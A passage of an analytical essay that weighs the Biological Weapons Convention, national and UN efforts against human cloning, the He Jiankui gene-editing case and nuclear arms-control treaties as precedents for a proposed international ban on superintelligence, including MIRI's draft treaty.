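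The disadvantage is that outsiders have to judge a country's intentions. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials considered this defensive, because they wanted to know how well the Soviet weapon worked, but they would surely have objected if Russia had done the same. In its yearly report on other countries' compliance with arms-control commitments, the U.S. State Department (2025) concedes that it struggles to tell some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work that the treaty forbids.

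### What the treaty leaves out

Under the other articles, members must destroy any weapons they have or turn them to peaceful use, must not help anyone else acquire them, and must forbid them at home. They also promise to help any member that suffers an attack, and to share biological knowledge for peaceful purposes.

The treaty created no body to check compliance, and for its first three decades it had no permanent staff. In 2006 members set up a small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025), which organises meetings and collects paperwork. In 2022 they voted to enlarge it from three people to four. By comparison, the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention employs about 500.

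The treaty also doesn't require members to declare what they have. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year on matters such as laboratories and disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The commitment is political, not legally binding. The most reports members have filed in a single year is 113, from about three-fifths of them. Nobody has to verify the reports. North Korea filed one in 1990 saying it had nothing to report, and has filed none since, according to the State Department.

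Sources can disagree even on how many reports a country has submitted. The State Department counts only two from Iran between 2011 and 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, which receives the forms, lists Iran among the countries that reported in at least three of the previous five years.

A member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. Only Russia has ever made such a complaint. In October 2022 it asked the Council to set up an inquiry into laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had helped to fund. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against,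 and the other ten members abstained.

In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) likens the ban's result to a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### Who cheated, and how anyone found out

The Soviet Union was one of three countries, with the United States and Britain, that kept the treaty's official documents. About two years after signing, it founded Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker while developing germ weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it grew through the 1970s and 1980s to employ tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had really stopped, and the treaty gave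 them no way to check.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson, a leading expert, found this plausible for some years. After the Soviet Union collapsed he took a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and showed that these places lay in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. If a leading expert could not settle the question from abroad after dozens of deaths, outsiders had little hope of detecting a programme that had no leak.

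Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed and ordered it to end.

Iraq's case is legally less clear, because Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. Between those dates, it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, a poison from mould. UN inspectors, who had far greater powers than any ordinary treaty provides, then searched the country for four years. They noticed that Iraq had imported much more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made the agents. A month later, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had loaded them into weapons.

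| Country | Joined the BWC | Weapons programme | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1975 | 1943 to 1969 | The government announced its end |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1975 | Expanded after signature; continues, according to the State Department | Defectors, then Yeltsin's admission |
| South Africa | 1975 | 1980s to early 1990s | Inquiries as apartheid ended |
| Iraq | Signed 1972, ratified 1991 | Mainly 1985 to 1991 | UN inspectors after a war, and a defector |
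| China | 1984 | 1950s to at least the late 1980s, according to the State Department | US intelligence; China has never acknowledged it |
| North Korea | 1987 | Since at least the 1960s, according to the State Department | US intelligence |

These programmes became known through defections, a lost war or the fall of a government, not through the convention's own procedures. People who draft a new ban can't count on such events.

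### The failed protocol and the present findings

After these discoveries, members spent several years negotiating a legally binding addition to the treaty. It would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and to accept visits from a new inspectorate. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat, since the same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon. They also argued that the visits would expose trade secrets and the country's defensive research.

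The first part of that argument has some merit, given how long the inspectors needed in Iraq. But members had no better system to replace it with, and they haven't agreed on one since.

The treaty's 189 members include all five permanent members of the Security Council. Israel has never signed, and Egypt and Syria have signed without ratifying. In its April 2025 report, the U.S. State Department concludes that two members, Russia and North Korea, have offensive programmes. It judges that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet effort and is now renovating a military institute near Moscow that once turned viruses into weapons. It is less certain about China and Iran, where it reports research that raises concerns but doesn't claim to have found an active weapons programme.

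These are one government's conclusions about its rivals, and the public version contains little of the evidence. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed an earlier edition as "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. American intelligence has been badly wrong before, as in 2003, when the US government told the world that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The findings on Russia are more believable, because Russia inherited a huge programme and has never opened its main military sites to foreigners. But no neutral body can confirm them, so a country that doesn't want to believe them can reject them.

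### Where the talks stand in 2026

Members took up the subject again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group can decide only by consensus and has to finish before a review conference in 2027. At their annual meeting in December 2025, members could not agree even on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

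The working group has done better. By the end of August 2026, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5% of the text of their report, according to CBW Events. Russia and Iran had raised most of the recent objections, but the United States had also questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures. One of the hardest disputes is about trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some members want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help somebody build a weapon. In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December.

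Even if the negotiations succeed, the draft would create only one body to advise members on science, another to help them cooperate, and a group to discuss verification. In August, negotiators were still arguing over what that group could discuss. The treaty, which was agreed in 1972 without inspectors, would therefore still have none for at least several more years.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". AI might well help analysts to compare members' reports with trade records or scientific papers, but it would not have got inspectors into Biopreparat. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* observes that such a system cannot create inspection rights that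 members have not agreed to.

### How much did the treaty itself do?

Advocates can point to three results. Bitter rivals signed the treaty, biological weapons became shameful, and civilian biology flourished regardless.

The rivals did reach an agreement, but it demanded little of either. The Soviet Union accepted a treaty with no inspections and then ignored it. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it had to give up almost nothing more. To halt superintelligence, two hostile powers would each have to stop something they are actively doing, and would presumably insist on checking that the other had stopped.

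There is better evidence that biological weapons are considered shameful. No government today admits to having them, whereas nuclear powers display their missiles in parades. Russia's 2022 complaint would have had little propaganda value if nobody minded the accusation. In SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological arms control, finds that the norm against these weapons remains strong even though the institutions behind it are weak. The treaty isn't solely responsible for that norm, since the Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of germs in war, and people feared deliberate disease long before either agreement.

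Shame also makes a weapons programme harder to run well, because the government has to hide it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argues that making a working germ weapon depends on skills that people learn from one another over years, and that secrecy hinders this learning by keeping teams apart. If so, the treaty probably hampered even some of the countries that broke it. Her work also suggests that few countries have these weapons partly because they are harder to make than people suppose.

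Civilian biology has thrived since 1975, but there was little reason to expect the ban to hold it back, because the general purpose criterion exempts all peaceful work. MIRI's limits on training runs, by contrast, would apply to peaceful work too.

Sceptics reply, as Grace suspected, that states gave up germ weapons because they had little use for them. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, wind and sunlight can spoil an attack, and the attacker's own troops may need vaccines. The timing supports this explanation. Britain let its offensive programme lapse in the 1950s, once it had nuclear weapons, and the United States stopped in 1969. No treaty yet required either country to stop. Both kept their nuclear weapons, and the United States also kept its chemical ones. In "A Farewell to Germs" (2002), a study of Nixon's decision to end the American programme, the historian Jonathan Tucker also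 gives weight to doubts about the weapons' military value, alongside scientific advice and political pressure over Vietnam.

However, the sceptics' explanation is incomplete. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still spent heavily on germ weapons for two decades, so its leaders evidently thought them worth having. The American Joint Chiefs disagreed with the president. Large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a few aircraft could infect people across a very wide area. Meselson's argument also depended on the weapons being effective, since he worried about how well they would work for countries that couldn't afford anything else. Germ weapons seem to have been of little use to the United States in particular, because it already had better weapons.

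Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. Between 1975 and 1997 a worldwide treaty, the BWC, banned the possession of biological weapons, but none banned the possession of chemical ones. In those years Iraq killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with gas, and no country carried out a biological attack on anything like that scale. The difference may be because the BWC worked or because commanders found gas more useful.

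Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has followed the treaty's meetings for two decades, believes the convention did much to prevent the wide spread of biological weapons that many people had feared. He may be right, especially about the many countries that never started a programme. A government with a mild interest in germ weapons had to weigh the risk of exposure, and after 1975 it would also have been breaking its word. But such restraint leaves little evidence for historians. In the cases they know most about, the treaty either came after the decision to disarm or failed to prevent a programme, so it had little direct effect on the countries that most wanted these weapons.

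The record is good evidence that a ban is possible. Hostile powers outlawed an entire class of weapons before anyone had used them in a major war on the scale they feared, though Japan had killed many people with germs in China during the 1930s and 1940s. But the record is no basis for predicting that a ban on superintelligence would hold. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's depositaries, violated it on an enormous scale for nearly twenty years, and a ban on superintelligence might not survive a single violation of that size.

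The treaty is useful as a model mostly for Article I, which has needed no amendment in half a century of rapid change in biology. Even Article I would need adapting, because it allows work for peaceful purposes, and a developer with entirely peaceful purposes could still build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

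## Did a ban stop human cloning?

No worldwide treaty forbids cloning people, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it. The biological weapons case is nearly the reverse, since governments signed a treaty against the weapons and some of those governments broke it. Max Tegmark cited the example of human cloning in October 2025, about a week after the launch of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, when an interviewer asked him whether regulating AI was still possible.

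In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, Tegmark says that anyone who could make a million clones of a person, with improved DNA, would earn a huge amount of money. But after much discussion in the 1970s, he says, scientists and the public decided that cloning people was disgusting and might make humanity lose control over its own species. Cloning became stigmatised, governments eventually banned it, and there are now no human clones. Tegmark concludes that society has stopped very profitable technologies before and "can do it again".

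In Lisbon a year earlier, he had used cloning only to argue that governments can ban one part of a field. Here he also claims that society held out against strong commercial pressure. That is true only if cloning would have been worth a lot and the stigma and the bans are why there are no clones.

Tegmark's dates are a little off. People did debate cloning in the 1960s and 1970s. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg discussed it in 1966, theologians took both sides, and in 1971 James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, urged the public to think about it before it became possible. But they reached no settled conclusion, and few countries passed laws. Tegmark may have been thinking partly of the Asilomar conference, which was about recombinant DNA. Most of the bans came a generation later, in response to the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

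### What governments did after Dolly

On 23 February 1997 news leaked that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who works on genetics, recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that governments around the world rushed to ban human cloning or to say that they already had. President Clinton barred the use of federal money to clone people. That November, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a non-binding declaration against reproductive cloning.

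In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a protocol for signature. It forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. This is the nearest thing to an international ban, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. By 2017, 23 of the Council's 47 members had done so, according to Langlois.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* lists about 46 countries that have formally banned human cloning, less than a quarter of the total. They include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, which do much of the world's advanced biology. But Langlois finds that most of the laws refer to the technique that produced Dolly the sheep and so would not cover newer methods. Canada's law is broader and forbids making a human clone "by using any technique".

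The United States has no federal ban on human cloning. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* gives the history up to 2015. The House of Representatives voted by 265 to 162 in July 2001 to ban all human cloning, including for research, and passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either bill. In 2007 the House rejected, by 213 votes to 204, a narrower bill that would have banned only the production of cloned babies. Opponents of embryo research disliked such bills because scientists could still create cloned embryos as long as nobody implanted them, which in practice meant the embryos would be destroyed.

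The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cloning in a 1998 letter. Anyone who wanted to clone a person would need the agency's permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. Greely reports that the agency stopped one laboratory in West Virginia. In 2015, seven states banned all human cloning, ten banned only cloning to produce children, and more than half had no law on the subject. One of these was Oregon, where scientists had cloned human embryos in 2013.

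Tegmark is right that many governments banned human cloning, including most of those whose scientists were most likely to succeed at it. But a scientist determined to clone a human could always have found a country where it was legal.

### Why the UN talks failed

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty banning only reproductive cloning. They thought a broader ban could not win consensus, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The broader ban would have included research cloning, which begins in the same way but never leads to a pregnancy. Scientists grow the cloned embryo for several days and then take stem cells from it, hoping to produce tissue that a patient's body will not reject.

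Hardly anyone defended cloning babies. In November 2003 India's delegate told the UN's legal committee that every state wanted to ban reproductive cloning but that they disagreed on how to do it, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reports that 63 science academies also wanted a universal ban, provided that research cloning stayed legal.

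Costa Rica, the United States and about 50 other countries, most of them developing, wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. The Roman Catholic Church supported them, according to CBS News. They feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of research cloning. Britain, China, Japan, Belgium and others wanted to allow research cloning and wouldn't accept a total ban.

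Each side proposed a draft, but the committee voted on neither. Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but by the end of 2004 governments had given up on a treaty and were drafting a declaration instead.

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* asks states to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that objects to all cloning can read this as a total ban, while one that supports research cloning can argue that its own laboratories do nothing incompatible with human dignity. Even this wording divided the Assembly, which adopted it on 8 March 2005 with 84 of the UN's 191 members in favour, 34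 against and 37 abstaining.

The vote on the declaration was about embryo research, so it is a poor guide to what governments thought of cloned babies. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists how each country voted. Germany voted for the declaration, but France, its partner in proposing the treaty, voted against. At least 15 of the 34 countries that voted no are on the Center for Genetics and Society's list of countries with bans of their own, while the United States, which has no federal ban, voted yes.

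UNESCO took up the question in 2008 and also failed to produce a binding treaty. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, describes a working group that recommended a treaty in 2008, only more dialogue in 2009, and a treaty again in 2010. Germany was by then among the countries that preferred the status quo, and a committee member asked why it now thought a treaty premature when it had thought one timely in 2001. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. Its members were more receptive to a ban in 2015, but this had led to no practical result by 2017.

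This history should worry people who want a treaty on superintelligence. Nearly every government wanted to forbid cloned babies, but they failed to agree on a binding text because they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Advocates of a superintelligence ban face a similar choice of scope. The one-sentence statement of 2025 is like the French and German proposal, since it names only what most people fear. MIRI's draft treaty is more like Costa Rica's, because it also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. People who want that research will oppose a broad ban, but a narrow one may seem to permit everything it leaves out.

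### How well cloning works

The technique behind Dolly is called somatic cell nuclear transfer. Scientists remove the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the DNA, from an egg. They fuse the emptied egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy, and a jolt of electricity starts it dividing. If it grows into a healthy early embryo, they place it in a surrogate mother's womb. Cloning this way is difficult because the body cell has switched off many of the genes an embryo needs, and the egg has to switch them on again quickly and often makes mistakes.

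Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 such fusions. Monkeys were harder to clone. Greely recounts that Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs and, by 2007, had obtained stem cells from cloned embryos but had produced no baby monkeys. A Chinese team led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu announced the first cloned monkeys in January 2018. In January 2024 another group in China reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. The group had replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

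| Cloned animal | Embryos transferred | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep, 1996 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaques from foetal cells, reported 2018 | 79 | 6 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques from adult cells, reported 2018 | 181 | 22 | 2, both of which soon died |
| Rhesus monkey, reported 2024 | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the famous cloned monkeys of 2018, came from the cells of a foetus. Copying an existing adult would require adult cells, and neither of the monkeys produced from adult cells in that experiment survived. Even with foetal cells, it took 21 surrogate mothers to produce two infants. The 2024 figures look more encouraging, but the scientists had picked those 11 embryos from more than a hundred, and one birth is too few to estimate a success rate.

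A clone that survives birth may still be unwell. Robert Lanza, who worked on cloning human embryos, told Scientific American that about 25% of cloned animals have overt problems. He compared cloning a human to putting a baby in a rocket with a 50–50 chance of exploding. The rate varies by species, and The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* reports defects after birth in 10% or fewer of cloned mice and pigs. Human eggs are also scarce, so a team could not practise on people as Mitalipov's team did on monkeys.

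The timing matters for Tegmark's argument because the bans of the late 1990s forbade something that nobody could yet do. Cloned human embryos died after a few divisions until 2013, when Mitalipov's team cloned embryos and took stem cells from them. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk had claimed the same result in 2004 and 2005, but his results were fraudulent. The absence of human clones before 2013 is therefore no evidence that the bans worked, and any real test of them began that year at the earliest.

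### Did anyone want a clone?

Tegmark's million clones would start life as babies, each needing a pregnancy and a home. They would have the same rights as other people, so the company that made them could not sell them or keep their wages. A clinic could earn money from cloning only by charging people who wanted a cloned child. Tegmark's example also includes improving the clones' DNA, which is gene editing, a separate technology.

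Some people did offer to clone humans. Greely describes Richard Seed, a physicist who announced that he would do so and then seems to have done nothing, and two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, who said they had started cloned pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group that believed aliens had told them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid, which by 2004 claimed to have produced 14 cloned children. It never let outsiders test them, and few people believe the claim.

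Others expected the demand to come from ordinary patients. In 2007 Brendan Tobin, a lawyer who had co-written a UN University report on cloning, told IPS that human clones were "absolutely inevitable" and that tens of millions of infertile couples might welcome them. But most of those couples want a child rather than a copy of one parent, and many can have a child through IVF or donated eggs or sperm at far lower risk.

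Several experts think there was never much reason to clone anyone. George Annas, a bioethicist at Boston University, says in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that there is no point. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell scientist in London, says in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* that nobody has really suggested a good reason for doing it. There is some demand, however. Greely mentions grieving parents, and billionaires who openly pursue immortality. Companies already clone dogs, livestock and polo ponies, and they survive despite small markets.

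A different kind of demand for human cloning may now be appearing. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that John Schloendorn, the founder of a Californian start-up called R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as back-up human bodies, according to an excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society. The company says publicly that it is developing animal "organ sacks" without brains, to replace animal testing. According to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*, it called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false". Whatever the truth about R3 Bio, a spare body would be worth far more to a rich, ageing person than a baby with the same genes. If someone could make one, existing laws and public disgust would have to hold back much stronger demand than they have so far. It is also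 unclear whether a body without a brain would count as a "human being" under the Council of Europe's protocol.

### Why there are no clones

Law can't be the whole explanation, because most countries have no formal ban. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas when American regulators shut its laboratory. Fertility doctors have also moved their work abroad, with more success. In 2016 John Zhang, who ran a clinic in New York, announced the birth of a boy conceived using a technique related to cloning. To avoid an inherited disease, his team had moved the mother's nucleus into a donor's egg. American rules did not allow this, so they implanted the embryo in Mexico. A family wanted the treatment and a doctor was willing to provide it, so the law changed only where it happened.

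Human cloning carries a stigma. In Gallup's regular polls, only about one in ten Americans say cloning humans is morally acceptable, while about a third say the same of cloning animals. That stigma can deter fertility doctors, who have reputations to protect, and university scientists, who need grants. But it didn't deter Seed, Antinori, Zavos or the Raëlians, who seem to have enjoyed the outrage.

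Greely notes that would-be cloners were loudest when nobody knew how to clone a human embryo, and fell silent around the time it became possible. The laws had hardly changed in between, and the cloning of monkeys in 2018 should, if anything, have encouraged new attempts. Greely considers several explanations, including the possibility that gene editing drew ambitious scientists away, but ends by calling it a real mystery. Perhaps some of the early would-be cloners mainly wanted attention. They could get it easily in 2001, but after Clonaid and Hwang, journalists would have asked for a DNA test.

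The danger of cloning to mothers and children deters almost every competent doctor, and would do so even without a law. This danger is hard to separate from stigma, because people are disgusted partly by the miscarriages and sick babies that a first success would require.

Better evidence could tell these explanations apart:

- If law is the main barrier, attempts should gather in countries without a ban, as some fertility treatments do.
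- If medical danger is the main barrier, clinics should start offering cloning once it is about as safe in monkeys as IVF is in people.
- If stigma is the main barrier, people should go on asking for clones after the technique becomes safe and legal, and doctors should go on refusing them.
- If demand is weak, few people should ask even then. Records of inquiries at fertility clinics in countries without bans would be a good place to look now.

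On present evidence, danger and weak demand probably explain most of the absence of human cloning. Law and stigma make that absence more likely to last. This weakens Tegmark's version of the argument, which depends on cloning having been "very profitable".

One reasonable reply on his behalf is that cloning may be dangerous and unpopular partly because governments banned it so early. Nobody built an industry, investors stayed away, and no clinic spent 20 years improving the technique as clinics did with IVF. If so, the bans worked by keeping the technology from improving. But animal cloning stayed legal and continued for decades, sometimes with public money, and its success rates are still low. The US government funded more than three dozen projects on cloning other primates between 1991 and 2004, according to The New Atlantis. The reply may also be of little use for AI, which already has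 a large industry.

### What happened when somebody broke the rule

Gene-edited babies are a useful comparison because the rules against them were much like those against cloning, and one scientist ignored them. In November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became twin girls. A third gene-edited child was born some months later. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Chinese guidelines forbade the work, and scientists in many countries condemned it.

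At the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. In July 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law intended to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026).

He Jiankui faced roughly the same obstacles as a would-be cloner. His work was taboo, risky for the children and forbidden by official guidelines, but he still did it. The most likely difference is that editing was much easier than cloning. CRISPR was cheap, the embryos came from ordinary IVF and the couples wanted children. He could also claim a medical purpose. This single case suggests that a taboo can fail once a technique becomes easy and somebody sees a benefit in it. Investors are still interested in editing. In late 2025 an American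 start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely.

For medical ethics, the episode looks like a partial success. The authorities punished the offender, other scientists mostly kept to the rule, and governments made it stricter. But the authorities acted only after the children were born. If Scher and colleagues are right that a single breach might be fatal, a ban on superintelligence could not rely on punishment after the fact, since there might be no one left to impose it. Enforcers would have to catch the developer before the breach, which the authorities did not do in He's case.

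### Other technologies that people resisted

Cloning is a famous example, but it may not be the best one. AI Impacts, where Katja Grace works, has looked for better ones. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This definition excludes cases where the technology was worth little or the developer feared only for itself.

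The group has studied three cases closely. Its list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives rough values for each:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to limit warming, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the experiments that would have to come first.
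- Nuclear power in the countries that resisted it might have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year and saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI Impacts blames the incentives of ethics boards, which have more to fear from a trial that harms somebody than from one that never takes place.

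AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering only among the plausible cases it hasn't investigated, and doesn't list human cloning at all. Advocates who want to show that people can resist large rewards would do better to start with these three cases, though they are imperfect. Geoengineering, for example, would benefit the whole world, so no single country has had much reason to pay for it alone. None of the three depended on a worldwide ban, and the restraint came mostly from critics, ethics boards and national governments.

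Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need much more analysis. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones that were planned but never built. When they do remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

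The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, and Maas may make it in some of his own examples. He writes that electric cars lost ground in the early 20th century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. But batteries were heavy and gave cars a short range, which would have put off many buyers anyway. Maas accepts that motives are hard to untangle. By his account, many projects ended because of cost, political infighting or doubts that they would work. States held back out of genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases, which are the ones that matter most to advocates of a ban.

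Maas also identifies three conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: a long and uncertain path to the finished product with nothing profitable to sell on the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Human cloning fits the first and third fairly well. Apart from a small trade in cloned animals, nobody earns anything until a healthy baby is born, and the public has disliked the idea from the beginning. Maas thinks all three conditions are weaker or absent for AI, whose developers can sell each model while they work on the next.

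## What do the draft treaties borrow from nuclear and chemical arms control?

A treaty on superintelligence would need rules on inspection, secrecy and punishment, and the BWC and the cloning bans offer little on these. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 has a preamble and fifteen articles. In their notes on its precedents, Scher and colleagues cite mostly nuclear treaties, the CWC and American law.

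Those notes cite the BWC only in Article XIV, because its members meet every five years to strengthen it with voluntary measures. They mention Asilomar as a case of scientists agreeing to restrict their own research. They don't mention the bans on human cloning, and the appendices, which cover first steps, a possible timetable and the search for existing chips, cite neither the BWC nor the cloning bans. The faults of the bioweapon and cloning bans therefore do little to weaken the draft, which depends much more on how the nuclear and chemical treaties worked and how closely its clauses resemble theirs.

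### A promise about something that doesn't exist yet

The draft treaty's preamble follows the NPT's, which begins with the devastation of nuclear war and promises every member the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. The draft begins with human extinction and promises continued access to safe AI. It would also let only members own large clusters of AI chips, and only under supervision, much as the NPT lets countries without nuclear weapons run reactors if they accept inspections.

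Article I, the main promise, also follows the NPT, but the drafters admit that the NPT limited a threat that already existed. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and it let them keep their arsenals. Nobody has a superintelligence, and the draft is meant to prevent anyone from building one.

Scher and colleagues use the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, part of a wider convention on inhumane weapons, as a precedent for banning something new. Members of the protocol may not use lasers designed to blind people permanently, or transfer them to anyone. It is a rare example of governments outlawing a weapon before any army had used it on a large scale.

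However, the protocol doesn't forbid anyone to develop a blinding laser, and a Chinese company was already marketing one in 1995. The drafters concede that its wording would not stop a country from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. This matters little for lasers, which do harm only when used. A superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as somebody finishes building it, so the draft adds a clause forbidding activities that "materially advance" towards one. Armies also gave up little by accepting the protocol, because they had many other ways to disable an enemy.

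### Limits, inventories and factories

The draft's central rule is a ceiling on the computation used in a training run. Its first precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The drafters like numerical limits because such limits avoid arguments over the meaning of words.

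But a numerical limit can also cause disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to measure an underground explosion from thousands of miles away, and American officials repeatedly accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Both sides said in 1976 that they would respect the limit, but the treaty didn't formally take effect until 1990, after they had accepted better measurements.

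The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better match, because MIRI's ceiling is lower than the computation that many existing models required. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleship tonnage to less than they already had or were building, and scrapped dozens of ships listed by name in the treaty. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving. Meanwhile the navies competed in building large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. AI companies under a ceiling on computation would have the same reason to look for gains elsewhere, above all in better algorithms, so the draft restricts research as well.

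MIRI's draft treaty models its inventories on START I, the 1991 US–Soviet agreement to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. Under START I, each side gave the other the coordinates and site diagrams of its declared weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Under MIRI's draft, members would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would list each cluster's location and, where possible, serial numbers, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. START I also kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. The draft likewise asks members to avoid housing AI chips with other computers.

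The drafters' plan for tracking new chips draws on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. Each country could station inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other for up to 13 years. The inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the main processor for advanced AI chips, which is few enough to monitor this way. But the drafters admit that a chip's purpose is harder to judge from the outside than a missile's.

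Existing law offers a fairly good answer to Scher's worry that companies, not governments, own AI. The CWC applies to private chemical firms, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American ones comply. A permanent inspector in a private data centre would be new, but the US government already stations inspectors in other industries. Its nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present.

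### Who lets inspectors in?

The draft relies on the IAEA for monitoring inside data centres. According to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, the agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

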